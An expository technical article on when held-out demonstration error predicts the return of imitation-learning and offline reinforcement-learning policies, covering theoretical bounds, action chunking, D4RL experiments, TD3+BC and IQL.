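For B, the bound is $1 \times 100 \times 0.005 = 0.5$, which equals its actual drop in success rate. For A, the bound is 4.95, which is uninformative because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1. B has the lower held-out error, so selecting on that error picks B. More held-out data would not help, since both error rates in this example are exact.

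The bound fails to separate the two policies because it charges $R$ for every mistake. The true price of a mistake is the return it forfeits, and adding up these prices gives the gap exactly:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\,t}_{\pi^*}}\Big[Q^{\hat\pi}_t\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big) - Q^{\hat\pi}_t\big(s,\hat\pi(s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $d^{\,t}_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of the expert's states at step $t$, and $Q^{\hat\pi}_t(s,a)$ is the true expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and following the learned policy afterwards. Every term is zero for A, while B has one nonzero term, equal to 0.5. The demonstrations supply the states but not the values of $Q$, which depend on what the learned policy would do next. Scores that give extra weight to decisive steps are attempts to approximate these values.

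### Recovering from mistakes

The roles in this formula can be swapped, so that the states come from the policy's own rollouts and $Q$ describes what happens when the expert takes over after a mistake. Let $u$ be the largest drop in return that one mistake can cause if the expert acts from the next step on, and let $\epsilon$ be the policy's average error rate on the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues show that the gap in return is at most $u\,H\,\epsilon$.

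A task with a small $u$ is called *recoverable*. If the operator of the arm could still finish 98% of attempts after any single wrong command, $u$ would be 0.02. An error rate of 1% over 514 steps would then lower the success rate by at most about 0.10, compared with 5.14 under the $RHL$ bound. In the worst case $u$ can be as large as $R$, which makes the bound no tighter than $RHL$.

Behaviour cloning doesn't get this protection automatically. Held-out demonstrations measure the policy's error rate on the states the expert visits, whereas $\epsilon$ is its error rate on the states it visits itself. After a cloned policy makes a mistake, it has to recover without the expert's help, perhaps from a state that never occurs in the training data.

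Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger* (dataset aggregation) to close this gap. After an initial round of cloning, the current policy acts, the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the correct action, and the algorithm retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. If some policy in the class can fit all the collected data well, then after enough rounds at least one of the trained policies has a low error rate on the states it reaches itself. Choosing the final policy requires validation data from the policies' own rollouts.

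A laboratory could estimate $u$ by deliberately giving wrong commands and letting the operator rescue the attempt. Estimating $\epsilon$ takes rollouts and an expert who can label them, which is much of the work that held-out loss is meant to avoid. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a more recent theory paper, studies experts whose feedback is noisy and also tests policies on their own states. Its procedure tests candidate policies one at a time on the states each of them reaches, which removes a dependence on the horizon but requires an amount of data proportional to the number of candidates.

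### Log loss compares whole trajectories

When a policy outputs action probabilities, the probability of a trajectory is the product of those probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest total log loss, $-\sum_t \log\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, makes the complete demonstrations most probable, even though each term in the sum involves a single step.

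Foster, Block and Misra used this fact in 2024 to remove the horizon from the guarantee. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate their result for a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert. If training finds the candidate with the lowest log loss on $n$ independent demonstrations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

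$$D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2 .$$

$P^\pi$ is the distribution over whole trajectories $\tau$ when the policy $\pi$ acts. The *Hellinger distance* $D_{\mathrm H}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and its square ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that do not overlap.

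The gap in return is at most $R\,D_{\mathrm H}$. For a deterministic expert it is at most $R\,D_{\mathrm H}^2$, which is a tighter bound when the distance is below 1. To see why, suppose the policy repeats all the expert's actions along a given trajectory with probability $q$, and so departs from it with probability $1-q$. That trajectory contributes $2(1-\sqrt q)$ to the squared distance, which is never smaller than $1-q$.

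With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the squared distance is at most 0.034. The policy's success rate is then within 3.4 percentage points of a deterministic expert's, or within 18 points of a stochastic one's. The same bounds hold whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

This is compatible with the $RHL$ bound, which applies to a given error rate and doesn't predict how low training will push it. The newer result shows that the chance of *any* mismatch in a whole demonstration shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, however long they are. But if every step has its own reward, $R$ still grows with $H$, and the gap can grow too.

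The set $\Pi$ must not grow with the horizon $H$ either. A single network that acts at every step meets this condition, but a separate policy for each step would make $\log|\Pi|$ proportional to $H$. The size of real networks is a more serious obstacle. Ten million 16-bit parameters allow $2^{160{,}000{,}000}$ different policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 110 million, and the bound for a deterministic expert becomes informative only after more than 200 million demonstrations. Subtler measures of class size exist, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that the result extends to infinite classes. But a guarantee that covers every policy a large network could have learned will rarely be informative with a hundred demonstrations.

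Held-out demonstrations avoid the problem because they test only the policy that training actually produced.

### The unknown entropy of the expert

Let $\ell$ be the policy's expected log loss, summed over a held-out demonstration. It splits into two parts:

$$\ell = \underbrace{\mathcal{H}}_{\text{entropy of the expert's choices}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\pi^*}\,\|\,P^{\hat\pi}\big)}_{\text{excess due to the policy}}, \qquad D_{\mathrm H}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}.$$

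The entropy $\mathcal H$ is the noise floor for log loss, and the excess loss $\ell-\mathcal H$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The KL divergence is at least as large as the squared Hellinger distance, so the gap in return is at most $R\sqrt{\ell-\mathcal H}$. This bound doesn't depend on the size of $\Pi$ or on whether $\Pi$ contains the expert.

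For a deterministic expert with discrete actions, the entropy is zero and the gap has a sharper upper bound of $R\,(1-e^{-\ell})$. This is the case where a practitioner can turn a held-out log loss directly into a guarantee. Policy B from the decisive-step example has $\ell = \ln 2$, so the bound is again exactly 0.5. Policy A never fails, but it has $\ell = -99\ln 0.95 = 5.08$ and a bound of 0.994.

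So log loss also ranks A and B wrongly, and a result from Rohatgi and colleagues explains why. In tasks where the state includes the full history, the furthest a policy can fall behind the expert under any reward with a total between 0 and 1 equals the *total variation distance* between their trajectory distributions. This distance is 0.994 for A, because only 0.6% of its runs match the expert at every step, and 0.5 for B. A would be the worse policy if the reward were given only for perfect imitation. But because the distance covers every possible reward, it counts differences that the actual reward ignores.

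Held-out loss is also hard to interpret when the expert is stochastic, because the expert's entropy $\mathcal H$ is usually unknown. Suppose an operator chooses at random between two equally good buttons on 70 of the 100 steps in a run and has only one sensible choice on the rest. The entropy is $70\ln 2 = 48.5$ nats, so a policy that matches the operator's probabilities exactly has a held-out loss of 48.5 nats. Now suppose another operator never varies, and a policy trained on this operator's demonstrations gives the correct button a probability of 61.6% at every step. Its held-out loss is also 48.5 nats, but it presses the wrong button about 38 times per run. Without knowing the entropy, we can't tell from the loss which policy is good.

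The expert's entropy cancels when two policies are compared on the same demonstrations. The difference in their losses therefore shows which policy is closer to the expert in KL divergence, though both could still be far from it.

If the expert is a program, researchers can record its action probabilities along with its actions and subtract the entropy from the held-out loss. Rohatgi and colleagues consider access to these probabilities natural when a small model learns from a larger one. A human operator can't supply them.

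### When no candidate matches the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the expert to be among the candidate policies. Human demonstrations probably violate this requirement for most robot policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* tested this on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy predicted an action best from the observation ten steps earlier. If people acted only on what they currently saw, the current observation would predict their actions at least as well as an older one.

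Rohatgi and colleagues show that in such cases the candidate with the lowest log loss can have a squared Hellinger distance of order $\varepsilon^2H$ from the expert, even when the best candidate's is $\varepsilon^2$. The error again depends on the horizon $H$, and more data does not remove this dependence.

Rare but large errors are one cause. For example, suppose a deterministic expert performs a task with 100 steps, and 1% of the demonstrations start with the ball in a far corner. Policy C copies the expert perfectly except in the corner, where it is confidently wrong and gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 0.1%. Policy D gives the expert's action a probability of 98% at every step of every demonstration.

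| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss per demonstration (nats) | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Runs that match the expert throughout | 99% | 13% |

Log loss wrongly favours D by a wide margin. C is also much closer to the expert in total variation distance, so this error, unlike the one in comparing A and B, does not come from which steps the reward depends on.

The result of a real comparison would depend on which demonstrations happened to be held out. A held-out set of 25 demonstrations has a 78% chance of containing no corner start, in which case C's measured loss is zero. If it contains one, that demonstration raises the average to 27.6 nats. A similar sensitivity appears in the theory, where the guarantee for log loss gets worse in proportion to $1/\delta$ as the required confidence rises.

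A more robust comparison limits the influence of any single demonstration. The *$\rho$-estimator*, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt from statistics, takes the ratio of the probabilities that two policies give to a complete demonstration and applies a function bounded between −1 and 1. The result is 0.47 in C's favour on an ordinary demonstration and almost 1 in D's favour on a corner start. The average is 0.45 in C's favour, so the method chooses C.

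Searching a whole network class with this estimator is impractical, but comparing a few trained policies takes little compute. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore split the demonstrations into parts, train a separate policy on each part in one half, and use the other half to choose among the policies. For 95% confidence, this takes about eight parts and four policies. The selected policy is as close to the expert as the best candidate, up to a constant factor and a term that shrinks with more data. The same argument applies to choosing among checkpoints, as long as the demonstrations used to compare them were not used in training. The comparison requires explicit action probabilities, which diffusion policies do not readily provide.

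Better selection doesn't help when all the candidates are poor. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that trains on a sum of separate losses for each step can produce a policy that is further from the expert than the best candidate by a factor proportional to $H$, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses an example in which the best candidate is already extremely close to the expert, so the result may have little relevance to policies with larger errors.

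### Continuous actions

Robot arms take commands such as joint angles, and a policy almost never outputs exactly the recorded number, so $L$ is 100% for good and bad policies alike. Hellinger distance is also at its maximum for two deterministic policies whose commands always differ by a thousandth of a degree, because they have no trajectory in common. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) concludes that the earlier guarantees do not carry over to continuous actions.

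The exact formula for the gap still holds, and it leads to a bound in terms of held-out action error. If changing an action by one unit never changes $Q^{\hat\pi}$ by more than $K$, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le K\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\,t}_{\pi^*}}\big\lVert\hat\pi(s)-\pi^*(s)\big\rVert .$$

Held-out demonstrations provide the sum but not $K$, which depends on whether the effects of a small error die out or grow while the learned policy is in control.

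To see how $K$ can become enormous while the held-out error stays at zero, let $x_t$ be the gripper's sideways distance from the ideal path, with

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is the command. With no command at all, the distance halves at every step. The expert uses $u=-0.3x$ and corrects even faster. But the expert is so accurate that $x=0$ in every demonstration, and every recorded command is zero. A policy that learns $u=+0.6x$ fits these recordings perfectly. Once it acts, the distance grows by 10% per step, and a deviation of a hundredth of a millimetre becomes almost 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

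Simchowitz and colleagues prove a much more general version. They construct tasks in which the system is stable both by itself and under the expert, and supervised learning achieves a small error on the expert's states. On these tasks, any method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth policy, with at most a fixed amount of added noise, has a worst-case rollout error that grows at least as fast as $1.05^H$ until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. The result also covers offline reinforcement learning, even when the method is given the reward. The error grows because the demonstrations fit two different systems, and a policy that imitates the expert well enough destabilises one of them.

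In a simulation of such a system, an ordinary network trained on squared error drifted badly. Diffusion Policy did better, and improved further when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Sending no commands or random commands led to larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than all the learned policies.

Dividing each joint's range into bins makes the actions discrete again, but the rounding errors can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) warns that some learned ways of dividing up the actions have low error on expert data but much higher error in deployment. Simple binning can avoid this if the resulting policy responds smoothly to small changes in the state.

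Engineers know one part of the error amplification, the settings of the low-level controller that moves the joints towards the commanded positions. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) defines an index of how strongly these settings amplify action errors into position errors. For example, a stiff controller might close half the distance to the target at each step, and a soft one a tenth. If the policy's action errors are independent from step to step, the variance of the position error is a third of the action-error variance with the stiff controller and a nineteenth with the soft one. Two policies with the same validation loss can therefore move quite differently if their controllers have different settings.

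### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

The negative results have exceptions that practitioners can use. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) analyse two more deliberate remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

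One way to limit rollout error is to execute actions in chunks. If the system is stable by itself and the chunks are long enough, the rollout error is at most the held-out error times a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. The robot has to execute the whole chunk; predicting many actions but executing only the first does not help.

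In the gripper example, suppose the policy predicts ten commands from one observation. It responds to a deviation with the same wrong first command, $0.6x$, but then predicts nine zeros, as in every demonstration. The deviation grows by 10% and then halves nine times, to about 0.2% of its original size. If the policy instead repeats the wrong command ten times, the deviation is 20% larger at the end of the chunk and keeps growing. The theorem excludes the second policy by assuming that the planned chunk would be stable in some model of the system. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a structural assumption, and an ordinary held-out score does not test it.

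The stability of the arm is easier to check. A controller that tracks position commands usually provides it, and an engineer can nudge the arm to see whether it returns. The controller does not stabilize the objects, since a ball that has rolled off the table will not come back by itself. Stability also only partly explains why chunking works in practice. On the 90 simulated tasks in the study of action chunking, a policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an older observation, matched or exceeded the success rate of executing chunks.

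The other remedy is to add random noise to each command before executing it in half of the demonstrations, while still recording the command the expert intended. The expert then has to correct small deviations, and the data includes these corrections. If the expert can recover from such disturbances and the system and policies are smooth, the squared rollout error is at most proportional to the horizon times the held-out squared error on this mixture of clean and noisy demonstrations. The system no longer has to be stable by itself. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, executing long chunks performed very badly, while adding noise to the demonstrations improved performance considerably.

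The noise also makes the held-out score more informative. In clean recordings the gripper stays at $x=0$, where the expert's $-0.3x$ and the faulty policy's $+0.6x$ are both zero, so the held-out error is the same for both. If the noise pushes the gripper one centimetre off the path, the expert's command is −0.3 and the faulty policy's is +0.6, and the held-out error reveals the fault before the policy moves the arm. Recording such data requires an operator who can complete the task despite the disturbances, and Zhang and colleagues caution that random noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous tasks.

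## Experiments on expert data where held-out error follows return

Theoretical examples in which low held-out error goes with poor return depend on particular features of the task, such as a single decisive step or an expert that no candidate policy can represent. Simulated running robots that earn reward at every step and learn from another neural network have few of these features, and on them lower held-out action error has mostly gone with higher return. Arnob, Islam and Precup (2021) made an early case for using held-out error as a diagnostic in offline reinforcement learning in *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained several methods on ever smaller expert datasets.

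### The D4RL benchmark

Their data came from *D4RL*, a public benchmark by Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020). It pairs fixed datasets with simulators, so that researchers can train a policy without interaction and then measure its return. The relevant simulated robots are HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which run or walk on two legs, and Hopper, which has one. A HalfCheetah policy receives 17 numbers describing the body's position and motion, and outputs six joint commands between −1 and 1. The reward at each step depends mainly on forward speed.

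Each robot has several datasets. The *expert* data come from a policy that ordinary trial-and-error learning has trained to a high level, the *medium* data from a policy whose training stopped early, and the *medium-expert* data from an equal mixture of good and worse behaviour. Most of these datasets contain about a million steps. To make tasks comparable, Fu and colleagues rescale the return:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of random actions}}{\text{return of the reference expert} - \text{return of random actions}} .$$

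Researchers had also been tuning their methods by running policies in the simulator, which gives over-optimistic results for methods meant to work without interaction. Fu and colleagues therefore allow tuning on some tasks and reserve others for the final scores. A reliable measure computed from held-out data would make tuning in the simulator unnecessary.

### TD3+BC

The method that overfitted most in the experiment was TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021) proposed in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It takes TD3, an existing actor-critic method for trial-and-error learning, and adds a behaviour cloning term to the actor's objective:

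$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\lambda\, Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average of } |Q|} .$$

The first term moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, and the second pulls it back towards the recorded action. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ makes the balance between the two terms independent of the reward's units.

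A robot with one joint shows how strong the pull is. If the actor could choose its output separately for each recorded state, the best output would be the recorded command plus $\lambda/2$ times the slope of $Q$. Suppose the critic's estimates average 500 and rise by 20 for each unit added to the command. Then $\lambda = 0.005$, and the best output is 0.05 above the recorded command, which adds only 0.0025 to the squared error. The actor moves far from the data only where the critic's estimate changes steeply with the action.

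On expert data, the critic also has little to improve. With the full datasets, Fujimoto and Gu report scores of 105.7 on HalfCheetah and 112.2 on Hopper, against 105.2 and 111.5 for plain behaviour cloning. The difference is large only on Walker2d, 105.7 against 56.0, and the cloning runs there varied widely.

### Training on less and less data

Arnob and colleagues compared TD3+BC with behaviour cloning and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the actor to actions that resemble those in the dataset. Their plots also include implicit Q-learning (IQL), another offline method. The training sets ranged from 1 million samples through 100,000 down to 5,000. Each sample is one tuple, and a HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so 5,000 samples are equivalent to five runs.

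Every training run had 1 million updates, regardless of dataset size, and the researchers repeated each run with five random seeds. Runs on smaller datasets therefore reused each tuple more often. With a common batch size of 256, a run would use each tuple about 256 times on the full dataset and about 51,000 times on 5,000 samples.

Arnob and colleagues report setting aside 2,000 expert trajectories, about 2 million tuples, to measure overfitting. They computed the mean squared error between the policy's action and the recorded action on both these trajectories and the training data.

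The gap between training and held-out error widened as the training set shrank. Policies trained on 5,000 samples had the lowest training error and the highest held-out error, and those trained on a million had the lowest held-out error. TD3+BC had the largest gap. In Arnob and colleagues' HalfCheetah plots, the error axis extends to 0.14 for TD3+BC and 0.06 for behaviour cloning.

Return was higher when held-out error was lower. TD3+BC was generally the best of the offline methods with a million samples and the worst with 5,000. On HalfCheetah, its return was highest at the dataset size with the lowest held-out error and lowest at the size with the highest error. Training error did not reliably indicate return. For IQL, it kept falling at every dataset size, including those where return did not improve.

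*Sparse-Reg* (Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup, 2025), a later paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague, reports that TD3+BC trained on 5,000 expert samples had an average return of −261 on HalfCheetah, about the same as taking random actions.

According to the 2021 paper, TD3+BC collapsed because its squared-error term dominated the actor's updates and made the actor memorise a small dataset. This can't be the whole explanation, because behaviour cloning trains on squared error alone and had a smaller gap. A critic trained on 5,000 tuples may also produce inaccurate value estimates in unfamiliar states and push the actor away from the expert's action there. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

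### Why agreement is to be expected

All the recorded actions in this experiment come from one competent policy, so copying them accurately is a good way to get a high return. The methods are also designed to stay close to the data. Training therefore does little to push the policy away from the expert's actions, and a large held-out error usually means that the policy has failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

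The expert is also easy to represent. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the HalfCheetah expert as a network with two hidden layers of 256 units that receives the same 17 numbers as the learned policy. A policy of similar size can in principle copy it exactly, which Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires.

When the reward arrives also matters. A running gait repeats the same movements many times, and the robot earns reward throughout, so errors on ordinary steps tend to slow the robot and reduce the return, whereas they had no effect in the example with one decisive step. Average error is therefore a more sensible summary for running, although an error that causes a fall can still reduce the return much more than other errors do.

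Finally, the experiment compares very good policies with very bad ones. Cutting the data from a million samples to 5,000 makes predictions worse on the expert's states and on the states a policy reaches by itself. Almost any measure of imitation would show a change this large, but choosing between two checkpoints that score 85 and 90 is a harder test.

### The exception: DAC

Arnob and colleagues also report a method that does not fit the pattern. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), which Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), is a form of adversarial imitation. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the policy's. Reinforcement learning trains the policy in the simulator, where its behaviour earns more reward the harder it is to tell from the expert's.

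DAC received the same expert samples as the offline methods plus a million steps of interaction, an advantage that Arnob and colleagues call unfair. As the number of expert samples fell, its return stayed fairly consistent and its held-out error did not change significantly. DAC predicted the held-out actions less accurately than the offline methods did but performed better.

Held-out error fell steadily as DAC trained, so it tracked progress within a run. But it failed as a way to compare DAC with methods that learn differently. Arnob and colleagues conclude that held-out error is most useful for comparing algorithms that mimic the expert.

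They explain the exception by noting that the recorded expert is not optimal, so a policy can do well without matching it. That is possible, but it isn't needed to explain the results at small dataset sizes, where the offline policies performed far worse than the expert, so DAC could beat them without surpassing the expert. A simpler explanation is that DAC interacts with the environment, so it visits the states that its own mistakes lead to and learns what to do there, while the held-out trajectories contain only states that the expert reached.

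A more direct test would also measure each policy's error on the states it reaches itself, which *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) calls evaluation error. This would be easy for HalfCheetah because the dataset includes the expert network's weights, so a researcher could compute the expert's action in any state that DAC or TD3+BC reached. If interaction explains the exception, DAC should have the lower evaluation error despite its higher held-out error.

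### Weaknesses in the evidence

Arnob and colleagues judge the agreement by comparing curves and report no correlation coefficient. A coefficient pooled over all the runs could hide the relationship within each run, because dataset size affects both error and return. For example, three checkpoints trained on 5,000 samples might have errors of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 and scores of 2, 3 and 4, while three trained on a million have errors of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 and scores of 90, 92 and 94. The *rank correlation*, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones, is −0.54 across all six, so lower error appears to go with higher return. But within each training run the correlation is +1, and the checkpoint with the lowest error has the lowest score.

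The stated validation set of 2,000 expert trajectories is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 1,000 trajectories for the HalfCheetah expert dataset in the version that Arnob and colleagues used, and 1,029 for an earlier version of the Hopper expert dataset. The HalfCheetah medium-expert dataset has 2,000, but only half of its data come from the expert. The public expert data are therefore too small for such a validation set, even before anyone sets aside a million samples for training.

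The paper does not explain the number. The researchers may have generated more trajectories from the expert's saved network, or the number may be a mistake. If the validation set overlapped with the training data, the effect would be greatest at full size, where the policy would have trained on the tuples used to test it, and the small gap at a million samples would be partly an artefact. The smaller training sets leave ample room for a separate validation set, so overlap is less likely to have affected the way the gap widens as the training set shrinks from 100,000 to 5,000 samples.

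The paper also does not specify whether the small training sets consist of complete trajectories. A set of 5,000 tuples drawn at random from a thousand runs covers far more situations than five complete runs, which start from only five initial positions, so it is less like what someone with five demonstrations would have.

If the reported sizes are correct, the validation set is 400 times the size of the smallest training set. Someone with only five runs could not measure held-out error this precisely. Holding out one of the five would remove a fifth of the training data, and the standard error would be about 45 times as large as with 2,000 runs. One run might still be enough to detect a complete failure, but the estimate would be too noisy to show small differences between checkpoints.

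Fresh data are now easier to obtain in simulation. *Minari* (2026) describes a collection of 338 datasets with public scripts for regenerating them, so researchers can create separate validation trajectories with new random seeds. The Farama Foundation's *Expert* page lists 1,000 episodes for the collection's newer HalfCheetah expert dataset, again too few for the split that Arnob and colleagues describe.

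The researchers also omit the noise floor, although they could have calculated it from the HalfCheetah dataset, which stores the expert's network and the probability of each recorded action.

Arnob and colleagues plot returns for expert, medium and medium-expert data, but report held-out errors only for expert data. Their evidence is therefore much too narrow to support their conclusion that validation performance can provide a "performance improvement guarantee" in risky applications such as self-driving cars and medical trials.

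### A repeat with sparser networks

*Sparse-Reg* is a better test in one respect, because it changes the amount of overfitting without changing the dataset. The method sets most of a network's weights to zero and keeps those with the largest estimated influence on the loss. It recalculates this selection every 5,000 updates during the first 200,000.

For the main comparison, Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup trained behaviour cloning on 50,000 samples and held out 200,000 tuples, which fit easily within the benchmark's datasets. The ordinary network had the lowest training error, but its held-out error rose during training. The sparse network had the lowest held-out error and a higher return than the ordinary network. Penalising large weights only partly reduced the rise in held-out error. These results are again presented as curves, with no correlation coefficient, but a difference in the amount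 of data can't explain them.

The paper also shows that an ordinary network can fail to extract all the useful information in a small dataset. The table gives IQL's average return on HalfCheetah expert data with different fractions of the network's weights removed.

| Training samples | 20% of weights removed | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −183 | 2,454 |
| 10,000 | −280 | 8,522 |
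| 50,000 | 6,686 | 9,939 |
| 100,000 | 10,728 | 10,574 |

With 10,000 samples, the denser network did no better than random actions, while the sparse one reached about 70% of the reference expert's level. With 100,000 samples, the difference disappeared. The number of samples a method needs therefore depends heavily on how it limits overfitting. Simply shrinking the network was not enough, however, since with 5,000 samples, IQL's return stayed near that of random actions when the hidden layers were reduced from 256 units to 128 or 64.

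The newer results also weaken the earlier ranking of methods. On medium data with 5,000 samples, TD3+BC had a higher return than IQL on both Hopper (1,388 against 782) and Walker2d (764 against 281), although the 2021 paper describes TD3+BC as the worst method on small datasets in almost every case. Its lead at full size is also uncertain. When robomimic, a robot-learning software project, re-ran the methods on the full Hopper medium dataset, BCQ scored higher than TD3+BC (63.9 against 61.0).

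*Sparse-Reg* still uses D4RL, so it does not show whether the agreement between held-out error and return extends to newer benchmarks. Its validation experiment also uses data from only one behaviour policy at a time, and the paper warns that comparing validation scores across data distributions could lead to wrong conclusions about performance.

Low action error can be misleading when the data do not come from an expert. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent build a Walker2d controller from recordings of a policy that was still learning. The agent selected a controller mainly for its accuracy in states that had led to high rewards, and reduced the squared error there from 0.086 to 0.073 on held-out development data. In the simulator, the controller scored 3.7 out of 100, and in at least 67 of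 100 runs it ended up behind its starting point. The lower error did not mean that the controller could walk, but the selection rule may not have made it worse, since the researchers did not run the baseline with the higher error.

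## Offline reinforcement learning that should improve on its data

Arnob and colleagues found that lower held-out action error went with higher return on expert data, where the recorded actions were worth copying. A dataset from a mediocre policy, however, contains many actions that a good policy should avoid. Offline reinforcement learning has to improve on such a behaviour policy, and it can only do so by departing from some of the recorded actions.

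### When good actions are in the minority

Suppose a controller has two buttons. In a certain state the good button earns a reward of 1 and the bad one earns nothing, but the behaviour policy pressed the bad one 80% of the time. A policy that presses the good button with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $p$, and its expected held-out log loss is

$$-0.2\ln p - 0.8\ln(1-p) .$$

| Probability of the good button (= average reward) | Held-out log loss (nats) |
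|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 3.69 |

The best imitator copies the 80/20 split, and its loss of 0.50 is the noise floor. The best policy in the table earns almost five times as much reward but has by far the highest loss, even compared with the policy that almost always presses the wrong button. Once a policy presses the good button at least 20% of the time, any further gain in reward raises its loss. Below 20%, gains in reward lower the loss, so a high loss can be a sign that a policy has missed the good button altogether. But a policy that presses the good button 1% of the time has the same loss, 0.93, as one that presses it 65% of the time.

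The conflict depends on data quality. Each bad action in the held-out set adds 4.6 nats to the total loss of the 99% policy. If only 1% of the recorded actions were bad, that policy would be the best imitator and the conflict would disappear.

If a training run starts near the behaviour policy and learns to prefer the good button, its held-out loss would rise from 0.50 to 3.69. On a plot, this looks like severe overfitting. The log loss on the training data distinguishes the two, because it would rise by about the same amount here but fall with memorisation.

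### Weighting the recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), one of the methods in the expert-data experiments, copies some recorded actions more strongly than others. As Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, explain, it trains a second value network $V(s)$ alongside the critic $Q(s,a)$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}\big(Q(s,a)<V(s)\big)\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big] .$$

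The parameter $\tau$ controls how unevenly the penalty treats values of $V$ that are too low and too high. At $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions, which is 0.2 in the button example. At $\tau=0.9$, the penalty for setting $V$ too low is nine times the penalty for setting it too high by the same amount, and $V$ rises to 0.69. At $\tau=0.99$, $V$ is 0.96, close to the value of the best recorded action. The critic then learns from the target $r+\gamma V(s')$, which doesn't require evaluating any action outside the data.

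The separate network also keeps lucky outcomes from inflating the estimate. A careless throw can bounce into the basket, for example, without having been a good action. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore fit $Q$ with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the possible outcomes of an action, and apply the lopsided penalty only when comparing actions.

The actor maximises a weighted version of the cloning objective:

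$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big] .$$

The difference $Q-V$ is the *advantage* of the action, and this step is called advantage-weighted regression. With $\beta=0$ it reduces to behaviour cloning. In the button example, each good action counts $e^\beta$ times as much as a bad one, so the ideal actor presses the good button 83% of the time at $\beta=3$ and 97% at $\beta=5$.

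Applying the same weights to the held-out tuples fixes held-out loss at $\beta=5$ but only partly at $\beta=3$. At $\beta=5$, the weighted average loss is 1.57 for the imitator and 0.13 for the 99% policy. At $\beta=3$, the imitator still ranks below the 99% policy, but a policy that chooses between the buttons at random ranks above it, with a loss of 0.69 against 0.77. Even with a perfect critic, the policy with the lowest weighted loss is the one that best matches the reweighted data, which is not necessarily the one with the highest return.

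The weights also depend entirely on the critic. If the critic swaps the two buttons' values, the weighted loss at $\beta=5$ is lowest for a policy that presses the bad button 99.8% of the time, and a larger held-out set would not correct the error. The weighted loss cannot be used to choose $\beta$ either, because its lowest attainable value falls from 0.45 at $\beta=3$ to 0.12 at $\beta=5$ only because the reweighted data are more uniform. It also does not reward a policy for choosing an action better than any in the recordings.

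### Overfitting in the actor and in the critic

An actor overfits by memorising which action goes with which recorded state, and advantage weighting can make this worse. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, a 2024 study by Park, Frans, Levine and Kumar, compared training and validation policy losses on a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot. With 100,000 tuples and $\beta=3$, the weighted actor overfitted severely. One reason is that a few tuples can dominate the objective, so the actor effectively learns from a much smaller dataset. A tuple with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts as much as nearly 3,000 tuples weighted $e^2$.

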